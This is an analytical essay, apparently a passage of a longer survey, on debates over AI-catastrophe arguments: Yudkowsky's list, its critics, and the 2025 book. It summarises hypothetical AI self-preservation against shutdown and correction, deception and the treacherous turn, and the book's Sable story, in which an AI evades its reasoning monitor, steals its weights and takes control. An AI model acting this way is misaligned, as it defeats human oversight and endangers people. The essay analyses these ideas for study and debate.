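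Items 23 and 24 concern corrigibility, the willingness of an AI to let people correct it or shut it down. Yudkowsky's argument is essentially the one Omohundro made with his chess robot, and he added that MIRI had tried and failed to solve the shutdown button problem. He saw only two basic approaches to alignment. One is to build an AI that wants exactly what humanity would want on reflection, so that nobody needs to correct it, but he thought this was far too complicated to get right on the first try. The other is to build an AI with imperfect values that accepts correction anyway. He compared this to training a system on arithmetic until it understands the general rules, then teaching it that 222 + 222 = 555. The system might learn the exception, but he expected the exception to fail on new problems.

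Yudkowsky was just as doubtful that interpretability research, which tries to look inside the network, would solve the problem. He argued that catching a moderately capable AI planning to kill people would not tell anyone how to build a stronger one that wasn't. Training the system to avoid thoughts that a detector flagged as bad would select partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that the detector missed.

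The last seven items are about people. Young scientists often start out too optimistic, fail, and become more cautious. Yudkowsky wanted alignment researchers to adopt that caution in advance, because the first big failure in alignment might leave no survivors to learn from it. He thought most of them chose problems on which they could appear to succeed. He also thought a world likely to survive would already have a written plan.

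### Hubinger's test

Hubinger, the lead author of the 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization*, called the complaint that nobody else had written the list "ridiculously unfair". He argued that no two overviews will match, because whoever compiles one chooses what to include. But he was confident that he, Christiano, Ngo or the MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant had already written about every core technical idea in the list, and he named a source for nearly all of items 1 to 36.

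He traced ten items wholly or partly to *Risks from Learned Optimization*, including inner misalignment and the claim that some problems appear only once a system is dangerous. He matched items 1, 2, 4 and 15 to Ngo's 2020 sequence. He cited a report from Christiano's Alignment Research Center for the unreliability of rewards and human feedback. The report was on "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows. His source for the first critical try was an essay arguing that the first advanced AI would matter enormously because later ones would probably resemble it. He set aside items 11 and 34 as replies to particular bad plans, and said the same of item 4, although he had also credited it to Ngo. He thought there were far too many bad plans to expect anyone to have answered each one in advance.

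Hubinger then checked some of his own matches. He drew items 32, 34 and 15 at random, replaced 34 with 14 because 34 was one of the replies to bad plans, and quoted the earlier texts.

| Item | Yudkowsky's point | The earlier text | A commenter's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Some problems may first appear when an AI could really defeat its makers | A deceptive system might wait for a good opportunity to act against its programmers | Very similar, though Yudkowsky's point is more general |
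| 15 | Fast gains in capability may break many safety conditions at once | Takeoff may be fast, which would leave people less able to react | Covers the fast gains but not the broken conditions |
| 32 | An AI can imitate people powerfully only if it contains an intelligence that works people out | Imitating human language might be enough to compete with other training methods at some tasks | Does not make the point |

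The commenter was right about item 32. Hubinger had quoted a discussion of whether imitation would be useful, whereas Yudkowsky was arguing that strong imitation would not be safe. For item 15, Ngo did connect speed with danger, but in the passage Hubinger quoted, the danger is that people have too little time to respond. Yudkowsky worried that several safeguards would fail together, which could happen even if people had time to respond to one failure.

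Three items are too few to tell how many of the other matches would hold up. Even if item 15 counts as a success, two successes out of three are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 10% to 99%. A failed match also doesn't prove that an idea was new, since someone else may have published it. Hubinger replaced item 34, so none of the items he had excused instead of matching were tested. Another reader thought he had excused item 4 too quickly, because it contains the deadline that makes the other difficulties so hard to deal with.

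The test is good evidence that most of the list was familiar to specialists by 2022, but not that Bostrom had already made the same arguments. Most of Hubinger's sources date from 2018 or later, and many are about trained neural networks, which *Superintelligence* hardly discusses. Yudkowsky joked in reply that much of the field was "myself wearing various trenchcoats", and a few of the ideas are older than Hubinger's sources suggest. The problem with rewards goes back at least to Yudkowsky's machine that fills the galaxy with smiley faces, and hidden deception is part of the treacherous turn.

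Yudkowsky also invited Hubinger to name difficulties that the list had missed, preferably ones that Yudkowsky had not invented. Hubinger produced five off the top of his head. One was that even perfect tools for inspecting a network might not be enough to verify its safety without access to its training process, because a deceptive system could have encrypted its deception during training. Yudkowsky answered that he had been trying to list more central difficulties. That may be fair, but Hubinger had shown that other people could find difficulties without Yudkowsky's help. One reader still thought it useful to have so many difficulties in one short document.

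### Christiano's reply

Christiano replied within weeks in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, which listed 19 points of agreement and 27 of disagreement. He agreed that powerful AI systems had a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly taking control from humanity, and that this might look like a sudden coup. He also agreed that training an AI to maximise a reward does not generally make it want the reward. He thought there was probably no reward function that people would be happy to have an arbitrarily intelligent AI optimise as hard as possible.

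Christiano's first disagreement was about the critical try. He accepted that people had to get alignment right the first time it really mattered, but he thought Yudkowsky often slid from this to the claim that they could learn nothing useful beforehand. Christiano argued that researchers can study small-scale models of alignment failures and test their methods on existing systems. He worried that nothing forces them to finish this work before someone builds a dangerous AI, which he thought made the institutional problem much harder and the scientific problem less so.

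He applied this to the argument about deception. If researchers fail to solve deception, they die whether or not other problems come later, and if they solve it, they can go on to study the rest, so the order in which problems appear has little effect on the overall chance of success. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* defends Yudkowsky on the grounds that he had explicitly allowed for researchers producing problems early. Yudkowsky did allow for this, but he thought researchers were unlikely to foresee every problem, so the two men differed mainly about how well the early work would go.

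Christiano rejected the idea of a pivotal act altogether. He argued that aligned AI could make the world safer by speeding up alignment research, by demonstrating the danger convincingly, or by using up opportunities that an unaligned AI would otherwise exploit, and that none of these has to be decisive alone. He thought a developer with enough power to destroy the world's chips could dictate a new world order, and that governments would see the developer as a threat to their existence. He believed ordinary policy was unlikely to succeed, but that its chance of success was higher than the chance of survival Yudkowsky gave humanity.

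Like Garfinkel, Christiano found the comparison with evolution weak, and he suggested animal breeding as a closer one. He expected that humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would be friendly and correctable across the present range of human behaviour, though the method might eventually fail at levels far beyond current human abilities. He gave little weight to MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility, because he doubted that MIRI could solve most of the problems that established research fields solve routinely.

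Christiano was blunter than Hubinger about the list's novelty. He wrote that its main contribution was "collecting up points that have been made in the past and ranting about them". He said the ELK report described at least ten difficulties as serious as the 20 or so technical ones in Yudkowsky's list. By his estimate, about half of the ELK difficulties were also in the list.

### The DeepMind survey

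In August 2022 Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, posted *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, in which eight members of the company's alignment team gave their views on every item. The summary lists nine items with the most agreement, four with the most disagreement and 16 that divided the team. The item about the first critical try is among the 14 in none of these groups. The written comments on it mostly agree, but two respondents called it misleading and referred to Christiano's objection.

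The counts are only a rough guide. Some respondents rated Yudkowsky's own words, and others rated one-sentence summaries. Respondents often accepted a statement but doubted it mattered as much as he thought, and the survey had no separate rating for that.

| Item | Christiano | The eight at DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| 6. A pivotal act is necessary | Disagreed | Most disagreement |
| 13. Many problems appear only in very capable systems | Disagreed | Divided |
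| 16. Training on a goal does not instil that goal | Agreed | Most agreement |
| 18. Reward is not a reliable measure of alignment | Largely agreed | Most agreement |
| 23. Corrigibility conflicts with goal-directed reasoning | Doubted that this makes it unworkable | Most agreement |
| 30. People cannot check an output powerful enough to save the world | Disagreed | Divided |
| 32. Imitating human words is not a safe route to powerful AI | Plausible, not obvious | Divided |
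| 35. Groups of advanced AIs will act as one | Disagreed for early systems | Divided |
| 42. A surviving world would already have a plan | Disagreed | Most disagreement |

The shared items are mostly about what training can fail to do and what an unaligned superintelligence could do. Fewer people shared Yudkowsky's views about how people would have to respond. The DeepMind respondents agreed that somebody had to end the period of danger, but not that a small group had to end it with one dramatic action. Some thought cooperation between governments and companies, perhaps with help from narrower AI, might be enough.

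This disagreement accounts for several others. If no pivotal act is needed, it matters less that weak systems can't perform one (item 7), that a system able to perform one would be dangerous (item 9), or that people couldn't check its plan (item 30). Respondents doubted items 9 and 30 partly because they rejected the pivotal act, and some accepted item 7 only if "pivotal act" meant a single powerful action. Counting these as separate disagreements would exaggerate how much the team disputed.

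Someone can agree with item 23, on corrigibility, as written and still expect to build AI that accepts correction. One respondent accepted that corrigibility conflicts with pure consequentialist reasoning, in which an agent judges every action solely by its results, but did not believe that all capable systems tend towards such reasoning. Another thought developers could avoid building systems that consequentialist.

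The survey covered eight volunteers from one safety team, so it can't show what machine learning researchers in general believed. One volunteer strongly agreed that AI would not stop at human ability and thought this claim might be a major source of disagreement with the wider field. Krakovna had hoped that other groups would run the same survey, but apparently none did. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, a later essay, traces the dispute to different views on the speed of takeoff, whether developers can align AI built with existing methods, and what kinds of argument should count.

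The 2026 reappraisal found that Christiano's expectations had held up better. He had predicted that early transformative systems would train on many smaller tasks with quick feedback and then combine these skills in large projects, at first with many people involved. "lc" thought this described AI development in April 2026 well and complained that Yudkowsky had made few checkable predictions. Several commenters defended Yudkowsky. One argued that danger might stay near zero through a series of small improvements and then rise quickly, so a run of uneventful upgrades was weak evidence of safety. This is a reasonable defence of the idea of a first critical try, and it would apply even without a sudden jump in capability, though it also means that experience with safer systems can do little to confirm the idea.

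### Does the list explain why an AI would kill people?

One LessWrong commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky never directly argues that AGI would try to kill everyone. He says repeatedly that optimising some signal or reward "will kill you", but mostly leaves out the steps in between. The commenter suggested adding two more points to the preamble, on why unaligned superintelligences tend to kill people and why the obvious solutions fail. Another reader, who had first heard of instrumental convergence that day, replied that removing anyone who might interfere with your goals was one of the first strategies that came to mind, so Yudkowsky could reasonably assume it.

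Yudkowsky had said that he was leaving this out, so the omission isn't a concealed change to the argument, but it matters for anyone who reads the list as a complete case. A wrong goal leads to human extinction only if the AI pursues it persistently and on a large enough scale for people to be in the way. Ngo had thought this needed its own argument and had left open whether AGIs would pursue goals this way. Carlsmith had included planning and strategic awareness in his definition of the systems he was discussing. Yudkowsky treats instrumentally convergent behaviour as part of the core of general intelligence. The DeepMind summary says that one of the questions behind the most controversial items is how strongly AI systems tend towards consequentialism.

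The items also serve a different purpose from Carlsmith's premises. Yudkowsky introduced them as true statements that contradict various people's reasons for thinking AGI would be survivable. Each is meant to rule out a particular hope, so refuting one does not refute the case. Accepting most of them does not establish the case either, because concluding that everyone will die requires believing that every hope fails, including any that Yudkowsky did not list. Christiano made a similar point when he wrote that hopes for alignment can be "disjunctive", meaning that only one of them may need to work.

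Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, cited the list to explain his own fears. He later wrote a shorter summary, *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, because the list focuses more on specific technical problems than on the basics.

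## What case does the 2025 book make, and how does it differ from its authors' earlier writing?

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for people who had never heard of orthogonality or instrumental convergence, whereas Yudkowsky's 2022 list was for readers who already accepted both. The book came out in September 2025 and became a bestseller. It starts by explaining what a neural network is and ends with a call for governments to stop the race to superintelligence. MIRI later described the book and its publicity campaign as something it had never tried before.

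Yudkowsky and Soares's main claim is that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI.

### The argument as premises

The book has no numbered argument, but one can reconstruct it in six premises.

1. Machines can become far better than people at almost every mental task, and companies are trying to build such machines.
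2. Present training methods produce minds that nobody understands.
3. Those minds acquire goals that their makers did not choose.
4. Most such goals give an AI reasons to take resources and to remove anyone who might interfere.
5. A superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity.
6. Developers get only one real attempt at aligning a superintelligence.

If all six are true, building a superintelligence with present methods kills everyone.

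Yudkowsky and Soares support the first premise by arguing that AI executives say they are building such systems, that AI may automate AI research, and that no physical law keeps silicon below the level of brains. They give no date. Kraus (2025) notes in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that they also avoid the term AGI because people disagree so much about its meaning.

The second premise is that AI is "grown, not crafted". Engineers arrange billions of numbers into a network, and an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts them, a little at a time, so that the network does better on its training data. The engineers understand the algorithm, but they can't tell from the finished numbers how the system will behave. Yudkowsky and Soares compare them to parents, who know how to make a baby but not how its DNA will affect its behavior.

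The third premise has two parts. The first is that training for success produces something that acts as if it wants to succeed. The chess program Stockfish defends its queen and sets traps, and the authors call this wanting to win, whether or not the program feels anything. The second is that what the system wants need not match the training target. Their main example is the familiar comparison with evolution, which left humans with a taste for ice cream.

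Their fullest example is an invented chatbot named Mink, which its developers train to keep users engaged. Scott Alexander describes several versions in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. In the simplest, Mink becomes superintelligent, puts people in cages and makes them chat with it all day. If Mink prefers artificial partners, it kills everyone and builds those instead. It might also discover odd strings of text that trigger its sense of engagement more strongly than any conversation, or come to prefer angry partners for reasons as hard to foresee as the peacock's tail. Yudkowsky and Soares expect many such complications at once. While Mink is weak, it hides its preferences because that keeps its developers happy.

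Mink also illustrates the fourth premise, since few versions of it have any use for living people. For the fifth, the authors compare humanity's chances to those of a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. As in earlier texts, their reasons are an AI's speed, its ability to copy itself and the new technology it could invent.

The sixth premise is the first critical try, which Yudkowsky and Soares now explain with examples from engineering. A space probe can fail in ways that no test on Earth revealed. Steven Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which cost more than a hundred million dollars and seems to have crashed because conditions on arrival differed from those its engineers had tested. In a nuclear reactor, a small error can grow faster than people can react. In computer security, an intelligent opponent looks for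 a case the defenders forgot. Yudkowsky and Soares think aligning a superintelligence combines all three difficulties.

These comparisons explain what kind of problem alignment might be, but they are weak evidence about how hard it is. Kraus points out that other comparisons are possible. For instance, nuclear weapons developed from ordinary explosives, while today's most capable AI systems developed from fairly harmless chat assistants.

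### The takeover story

Three chapters in the middle of the book tell a story about an AI named Sable. Its developer runs it for 16 hours on a huge number of chips to see whether it can solve hard mathematical problems, including the unsolved Riemann hypothesis.

The developer has told Sable not to improve itself, and a smaller AI monitors its reasoning. During the run, Sable begins to think in a new language that the monitor can't interpret, and plans to escape. It influences the training of the company's weaker public model, steals a copy of itself and pays for computing power with stolen cryptocurrency.

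Sable still needs people to keep the power on, so it doesn't kill everyone at once. It releases a virus that feels like a mild cold and causes cancer about a month later. Governments give it more and more computing power to find cures, and companies use AI to replace sick workers. Sable also delays making itself much smarter until it can be sure that its successor will share its goals. Ngo described the same obstacle in 2020. Sable then becomes a superintelligence, and people die either because it kills them or because its factories make the planet too hot to live on.

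Sable is a slower and more dependent AI than the one in Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, which had its own molecular machinery about a week after ordering the ingredients. Rob Bensinger, who replied to several critics for MIRI, said the authors made Sable's abilities stall at around the human level partly to show that their argument doesn't depend on runaway self-improvement.

Alexander thought the story worked against that aim. The new technique for using many chips at once is an extra assumption, and it happens to produce the single sudden danger that more moderate researchers doubt. He found the result "unnecessarily dramatic" and suspected that the authors were still answering critics from about 2005, who insisted that nobody would connect a dangerous AI to the internet or a factory. Companies now do both without being tricked into it. Kraus objected that the rest of the world doesn't change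 in the story. Sable's developer does no serious safety testing, there is no meaningful regulation, and nobody suspects an AI of causing a plague that lasts for years.

The story shows that an AI could need human help for a long time and still end up in control, but it can't show that this is likely. Better security or monitoring might have stopped Sable at nearly every obstacle it gets past.

### The halt, and the online supplement

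The last part of the book calls for an international treaty. Governments would monitor large collections of AI chips and let individuals own only a few without a licence. The limit might be as low as eight chips, a figure Shlegeris (2025) mentions with some alarm in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*. The treaty would also ban research that makes powerful AI cheaper to train. The signatories would enforce it as they enforce other arms control agreements, with military strikes on illegal data centres as a last resort, even if the offending state threatened nuclear retaliation. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the halt to last for decades and suggest using the time to enhance human intelligence, so that more capable people can work on alignment.

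The treaty replaces the pivotal act of 2022. Yudkowsky said then that an agreement would only buy time unless hardware and software both stopped improving. The treaty is an attempt to meet that condition, so his view of what has to happen has changed less than his view of who should do it. He was also far gloomier in 2022 about persuading anyone. In a post dated April Fool's Day that year, he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity".

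Alexander doubted that the design of the treaty needed so much space. He thought countries that agree on arms control usually manage to write the rules, and he wanted to know how they would come to agree. The book proposes ordinary politics, in which leaders signal that they are open to a treaty and everyone else votes, protests and talks to people they know.

Much of the supporting argument is online. A code at the end of each chapter links to a supplement where MIRI answers common questions, gives background and provides a draft treaty. One entry, MIRI's *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, compares AI developers to the founder of OceanGate, whose submersible took paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic*. It argues that warnings are useful only to people who know what to do about them, and that AI companies have not responded meaningfully to the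 ones they have had. MIRI's *Will there be warning shots?* argues that a superintelligence would not make a clumsy first attempt, so any disaster that people survived would come from a much weaker system. That leaves open how governments would react to such a disaster, a question Kraus thought the supplement dismissed too quickly with the remark that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks".

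### What changed from 2008 and 2022

| Part of the case | Earlier version | 2025 book | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | A main reason to expect a sudden jump (2008) | Possible, but not essential | Weakened |
| Orthogonality | Argued in 2008, assumed in 2022 | A parable in the book, a full argument online | Kept |
| Instrumental convergence | Argued in 2008, assumed in 2022 | Explained for beginners | Kept |
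| Source of the wrong goals | Values that are nearly right (2009), failures of training (2022) | Strange drives that training happens to produce | Replaced since 2009, kept since 2022 |
| First critical try | Central in 2022 | Central | Kept |
| Way out | A pivotal act by one project (2022) | An international halt | Replaced |
| Utility functions and a theory of agents | Prominent in MIRI's research | Almost absent | Dropped |

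Orthogonality is the clearest case of a premise that changed only in presentation. Chapter 5 has a parable about aliens who feel that a nest is correct only if it contains a prime number of stones. The technical name appears in the supplement, in MIRI's *Orthogonality*, along with an argument about titanium cubes. A person could work out how to make as many tiny cubes as possible for pay. Another mind could act directly on the same calculations and make cubes without being paid. That mind might understand ethics perfectly and still not act on it. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an earlier explanation on a site where Yudkowsky published technical essays, uses the same step from what someone could do for payment to what another mind could do for its own sake. Both texts also state that the thesis doesn't predict which goals developers will produce.

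The role of recursive self-improvement has shrunk much more. MIRI's 2013 edition of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* introduced Yudkowsky as the foremost researcher on the subject. The critic Clara Collier counted two sentences about it in the 2025 book's introduction but thought the rest of the case depended on it. Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, agreed in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that a rapid intelligence explosion had been a common theme at MIRI since its early days. But well before the book, Yudkowsky had begun to rely less on self-improvement. In one written discussion, he noted that Go programs had gone from never beating a professional to being far better than any human in about two years, because their designers had improved and simplified the architecture. He concluded that a sudden jump didn't require a system that improved itself.

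In 2008, Yudkowsky used the example of a nuclear reactor to explain how a small improvement could set off an explosion of further improvements. In the 2025 book, he and Soares instead use it to explain why engineers may have little margin for error.

The new material is mostly about AI as companies now build it. The argument starts from gradient descent, and the authors describe incidents with real models, including one in which OpenAI's o1, told to break into a computer system, found its own way to do it. cipher discusses that incident at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies Review, Part 2*. Such cases show that existing systems can pursue a task persistently, which gives some support to the third premise. The o1 incident doesn't show that the model had goals of its own, since it was doing what it had been told.

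Yudkowsky explained one of the changes in a private message that Bensinger quoted. He said the book doesn't put much weight on the old argument that an AI with almost every human value might still ruin the future, because present technology is too crude to give an AI values that close to ours. He was open about the changed premise, but his explanation reached people following an online dispute rather than the book's ordinary readers.

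### Has the framework changed, or only the vocabulary?

Peter McCluskey, who writes about AI risk and reviewed the book, thinks the authors have only partly moved away from their old framework, in which they expected a rapid intelligence explosion and described an AI's values as a utility function. He says they try to use a broader framework in the book, closer to that of mainstream AI researchers, but keep sounding as if they were reasoning within the old one.

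His evidence is that some conclusions seem to depend on the old assumptions. One is the supplement's claim that AIs won't keep promises to people. McCluskey found parts of the argument persuasive and became mildly pessimistic about such deals. But he thought the conclusion was plausible mainly if one AI gained a decisive advantage, and much less so if many AIs had to keep trading with one another. Another is that even a small flaw in an AI's values would be fatal. If a powerful AI maximises a single function, a missing term can be disastrous. Present systems have many conflicting drives, and McCluskey thought a more capable one might settle the conflicts by something like a vote, which could leave people with a share of the future. He had very low confidence in this view.

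McCluskey also questioned how the authors measure progress. They say researchers have made only a little progress in seventy years on understanding how to craft intelligence. He compared this to an estimate by economist Robin Hanson, who asked AI researchers how far their fields had come in twenty years and heard about 5–10% of the way to human ability. Hanson concluded that at least a century of work remained. But Hanson had asked people who worked on elegant models of probability, just as neural networks were beginning to improve quickly elsewhere. Alignment research might likewise succeed by a route that MIRI doesn't count as progress.

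Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment researchers to alchemists, who lacked the physics they needed. McCluskey preferred to compare alignment to training an army not to stage a coup. Nobody finds it mysterious that soldiers sometimes disobey, and many tests give moderately good evidence that they will usually obey. The hard part is checking that the training will hold in untested circumstances. A commenter objected that this comparison assumes the problem is already solved, since anyone who could reliably make soldiers obey only lawful orders would have solved alignment in general.

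Bensinger argued the opposite with an analogy to a coup. A ruler gives a general one new soldier a day and feels safe because the army grows so slowly. But one day the general will be able to take over, and tests from before that day may be a poor guide to what happens after it. Bensinger and McCluskey agree about where the difficulty lies but disagree about how much one can learn beforehand, and neither analogy settles that question.

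In a discussion of another review, *JDP Reviews IABIED*, one participant suggested an alternative to McCluskey's diagnosis, that the authors had not moved towards their critics and the critics had misunderstood them from the start. This explanation fits orthogonality well, because the old and new versions match, but it doesn't fit recursive self-improvement, because Yudkowsky did rely on it.

### The title and its qualified form

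The sentence in the book makes its claim conditional on present techniques and present understanding, but the title omits both conditions. Shlegeris, who once worked with Yudkowsky and Soares and now leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has some sympathy with the qualified claim but objected that the authors move back and forth between it and the unqualified one.

Shlegeris saw two ways to get from one to the other. The first assumes that someone will build superintelligence in a world much like today's. He had once argued this way himself, but he didn't think the authors were doing so, since they make no claim about dates. The second allows for a very different world, in which researchers may have decades more experience and may have spent years working with powerful AIs that fall short of superintelligence. It needs the further premise that none of these differences matters.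 He thought the authors believed this premise but said almost nothing to support it.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the step. Suppose that superintelligence built with methods like today's is certain to kill everyone, and that there is a 60% chance that the first one will be built that way. Suppose also that better methods would reduce the danger to 20%. The probability of catastrophe, if anyone builds it, is then

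0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68

This is high enough to justify drastic action, but it is well short of the certainty in the title.

The authors need the qualification "anything remotely like" because if every possible method were fatal, a halt would have to last forever, and there would be no point in using it to produce better alignment researchers. But the phrase is vague, and a defender could use it to dismiss contrary evidence. If an AI built in 2035 turned out to be safe, the defender could say that its methods were no longer remotely like those of 2025. The claim would be easier to test if the authors said which advances would be enough.

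Sympathetic readers have restated the book's thesis, some more strongly than others. *Book Review*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, adds a bracketed qualification to the title, limiting its claim to present conditions and techniques. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* takes the thesis to mean that building superintelligence with present understanding is "extremely reckless". Introducing a later interview with Harms, Wiblin states the core thesis as the claim that misaligned superintelligence will *probably* cause human extinction. Each version supports a halt, but someone could believe that building superintelligence is reckless and still think humanity will probably survive.

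### Imperfect and catastrophic misalignment

The philosopher Will MacAskill, a founder of the effective altruism movement, similarly complained that the authors often moved between two meanings of "misalignment". An *imperfectly aligned* AI doesn't always try to do what its developers or users intended. A *catastrophically misaligned* one tries hard to disempower humanity whenever it gets the chance. Current systems provide plenty of evidence of imperfect alignment, but that evidence doesn't establish catastrophic misalignment.

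Bensinger replied that imperfect alignment becomes a problem when an AI gets new options. He argued that training for success tends to produce many internal drives that together do well in training. Current models already seem to be a mess of such drives, and companies patch the symptoms without understanding the causes. For example, a chatbot may behave well until someone writes to it in Portuguese. A superintelligence would constantly meet unanticipated situations, and some of its drives would then stop producing the behaviour people want. On this view, an imperfectly aligned AI becomes catastrophic as it grows more powerful, even if its values stay the same.

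That is a reason to connect the two meanings, but only if the drives lead towards taking control. Harms at first agreed with Bensinger that any imperfect AI with a real opportunity to disempower people would cause a catastrophe. In *Max Harms's Shortform*, he wrote that MacAskill had persuaded him otherwise, because a nearly corrigible AI would be imperfectly aligned but might well leave people in control. Harms called the distinction "vital" and apologised for missing it, though he still doubted that companies would be careful enough to build such an AI. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith also takes the worry about alien drives seriously but finds it less pressing for AIs of intermediate ability, because people don't need those systems to have long-term goals that would be safe to pursue without limit.

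MacAskill's other example was a superintelligence that wants only paperclips but dislikes risk. It would rather have a guaranteed quantity of resources than an even chance of twice as much or nothing. If it values resources at their square root, for instance, 100 guaranteed units are worth 10 to it, while an even chance of 200 or nothing is worth about 7. Such an AI might accept a salary from people instead of risking a takeover attempt.

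Bensinger answered that taking control is sometimes safer for an AI, since people who stay in charge could build a rival. Harms agreed. A researcher who was writing a paper with MacAskill on the idea then accepted that it has an important limit, because an AI that places almost no value on resources beyond a modest amount will cooperate only if it thinks people are more likely to give it that amount than a rebellion is to succeed. He thought moderately powerful AIs could meet this condition, and that they might do enough safety research to prevent more dangerous ones from appearing. The idea gives little protection against a superintelligence that expects to win.

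The exchange was partly a misunderstanding about policy. MacAskill had written that the proposed ban was extremely unlikely to happen, could do harm if governments implemented it badly, and distracted people from more practical work. Bensinger thought he was asking governments to stand aside while companies raced ahead. MacAskill answered that he wanted an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach, including ways to slow AI down. He described the general position as putting the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 40%, and gave his own estimate as 1–10%. Shlegeris also told Bensinger he had misread the review, and Bensinger apologised.

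The remaining disagreement was about confidence. Bensinger said MIRI considers present alignment work insufficient, not irrelevant. MacAskill asked how anyone could be so sure that it would stay insufficient, given help from advanced AIs and perhaps extra time. Bensinger thought that an AI too weak to be dangerous would get stuck or mislead its users just as human researchers do, while one clever enough to solve the problem might work against its users. He offered this as a basic guess. It is a reason to worry about relying on AI for alignment research, but it does not show that the plan would fail.

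### How much did the audience matter?

Yudkowsky wanted to be blunt, and told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, that "Someone, at some point, just has to say what's actually happening". Many reviewers who rejected the book's conclusion still liked how it explained the basics. Shlegeris thought the first two parts were the best introduction to misalignment risk for a general audience, and Alexander said he would recommend the book to ordinary readers. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found it more accessible than the authors' earlier work but less coherent.

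Readers can use the supplement to check which omissions are simplifications. The omission of technical detail about orthogonality is one, since the technical version is online and agrees with the parable. Recursive self-improvement is harder to classify. Bensinger said that the authors wrote little about AIs speeding up AI research because it was uncertain and didn't affect the main point, reasons that concern the argument rather than the audience. Yet Harms gave it a large role when he spoke to Wiblin, arguing that almost any ambitious goal would become distorted as an AI repeatedly improved itself. He isn't one of the book's authors, but his account suggests that the idea has kept more of its importance at MIRI than the book implies.

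The book's public audience is a much weaker explanation for the missing premise that Shlegeris pointed out, because the supplement has plenty of room to explain why years of experience with weaker AIs would make so little difference. MIRI does argue there that an AI people can safely test operates under different conditions from one that could kill everyone, and that people couldn't tell a correct solution to alignment from a wrong one. Kraus thought the authors still hadn't explained why they expected such a sharp difference between the two kinds of AI. Shlegeris doubted that they could have improved the book on this point, because he thought their views on it were poorly worked out.

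Alexander pointed out that the book doesn't explain why AI should be an exception to most people's sensible habit of ignoring speculative disasters, an omission that matters more for the public than for specialists. People have this habit because so many of these disasters never arrive. Fears of overpopulation, for instance, led governments to sterilise millions of people by force to prevent a catastrophe that didn't come. He thought a convincing case would need this explanation, and that it might do more than another account of why alignment is hard.

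One reader suggested a simple way to address the gap between the book's evidence and its authors' certainty. The introduction could have said that a short book can't include everything that made Yudkowsky and Soares so confident, and that nobody should expect to finish it as sure as its authors.

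## Does the case still need a sudden jump in AI capability?

Bostrom's argument for catastrophe relied on a sudden jump in AI capability, but by 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares were saying that theirs did not. *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019) described people moving away from this premise before any of the four restatements appeared. Tom Adamczewski, who did the work at Bostrom's institute, argued that *Superintelligence* assumes a "discontinuity", a leap in ability rather than a steady rise, and that its conclusion depends on one. If he was right, anyone who gave up this premise had to find another to support the conclusion or become less confident in it.

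### What the jump did in Bostrom's argument

According to Adamczewski, Bostrom needed the jump in three places, starting with the decisive strategic advantage. To dominate the world, an AI has to be far stronger than anything that might oppose it, including other AIs. If progress is gradual, the best system at any moment is only a little better than its rivals, which people are already using for research, business and defence. A jump puts one system far ahead before the others can improve.

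Bostrom's treacherous turn also requires a system that is good at deception. If that skill develops gradually, some earlier systems will try to hide their goals and do it badly. Their makers will notice and will test later systems for deception. If the skill appears suddenly, the first system to attempt deception may already be good enough to succeed.

The jump also explains why people could not rely on trial and error, as engineers do for most problems. When each system is only slightly more capable than the last, a mistake will probably do limited damage, and the lesson should apply to the next system. After a large jump, the first serious mistake could happen in a system too powerful to correct.

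In a LessWrong discussion of the essay, one reader thought that many people who worried about a jump gave it a probability below 50%, perhaps well below, but considered it worth preparing for. Another pointed out that the old worry about whether an AI would keep its values while rewriting itself has nothing to do with sudden growth. The newer worry about arms races, by contrast, is based on the assumption that sudden growth would give an advantage to whoever moved first.

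### Risk from gradual progress

Adamczewski credited Christiano and Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, with an argument that still relies on the alignment problem but doesn't need a sudden jump in capability. If people deploy advanced AIs throughout the economy before they know how to align them, human values will gradually stop determining what happens. A reviewer who drafted a summary for the Alignment Newsletter explained that this argument depends on the gap between AIs and people, whereas a decisive strategic advantage depends on the gap between the most capable AI and its nearest rival. Even if a thousand evenly matched AIs kept one another in check, humanity could still be left with no influence.

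People might correct the problem while AIs are still weak. The reviewer found this answer unsatisfying because people may notice a fault without knowing how to fix it, or keep a faulty system because it is useful. The reviewer still expected people to cope, but mostly out of general faith in humanity, and wanted a specific account of how they would. Another reader imagined decades of worsening accidents, with some countries banning AGI research and others speeding it up in the hope that smarter systems would help. That reader was highly confident only that a 200-year takeoff would be slow enough.

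Adamczewski found that these newer arguments were less detailed than Bostrom's, and noted that Christiano and Grace seemed undecided about whether the harm would count as existential. By the comparison procedure's standard, Christiano and Grace had openly made a new argument with a less definite conclusion, so the charge of rewriting doesn't apply to them.

### Fast, sudden and continuous

Some of the confusion comes from the word "fast", which people use for both short takeoffs and abrupt ones. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* separates the two and treats the shift in arguments as a loss of confidence in a discontinuous takeoff, not a change in basic assumptions. That is a fair description of many people in the field. But anyone who became less confident in a jump should also have lowered their estimate of the risk, unless they had come to think gradual progress more dangerous.

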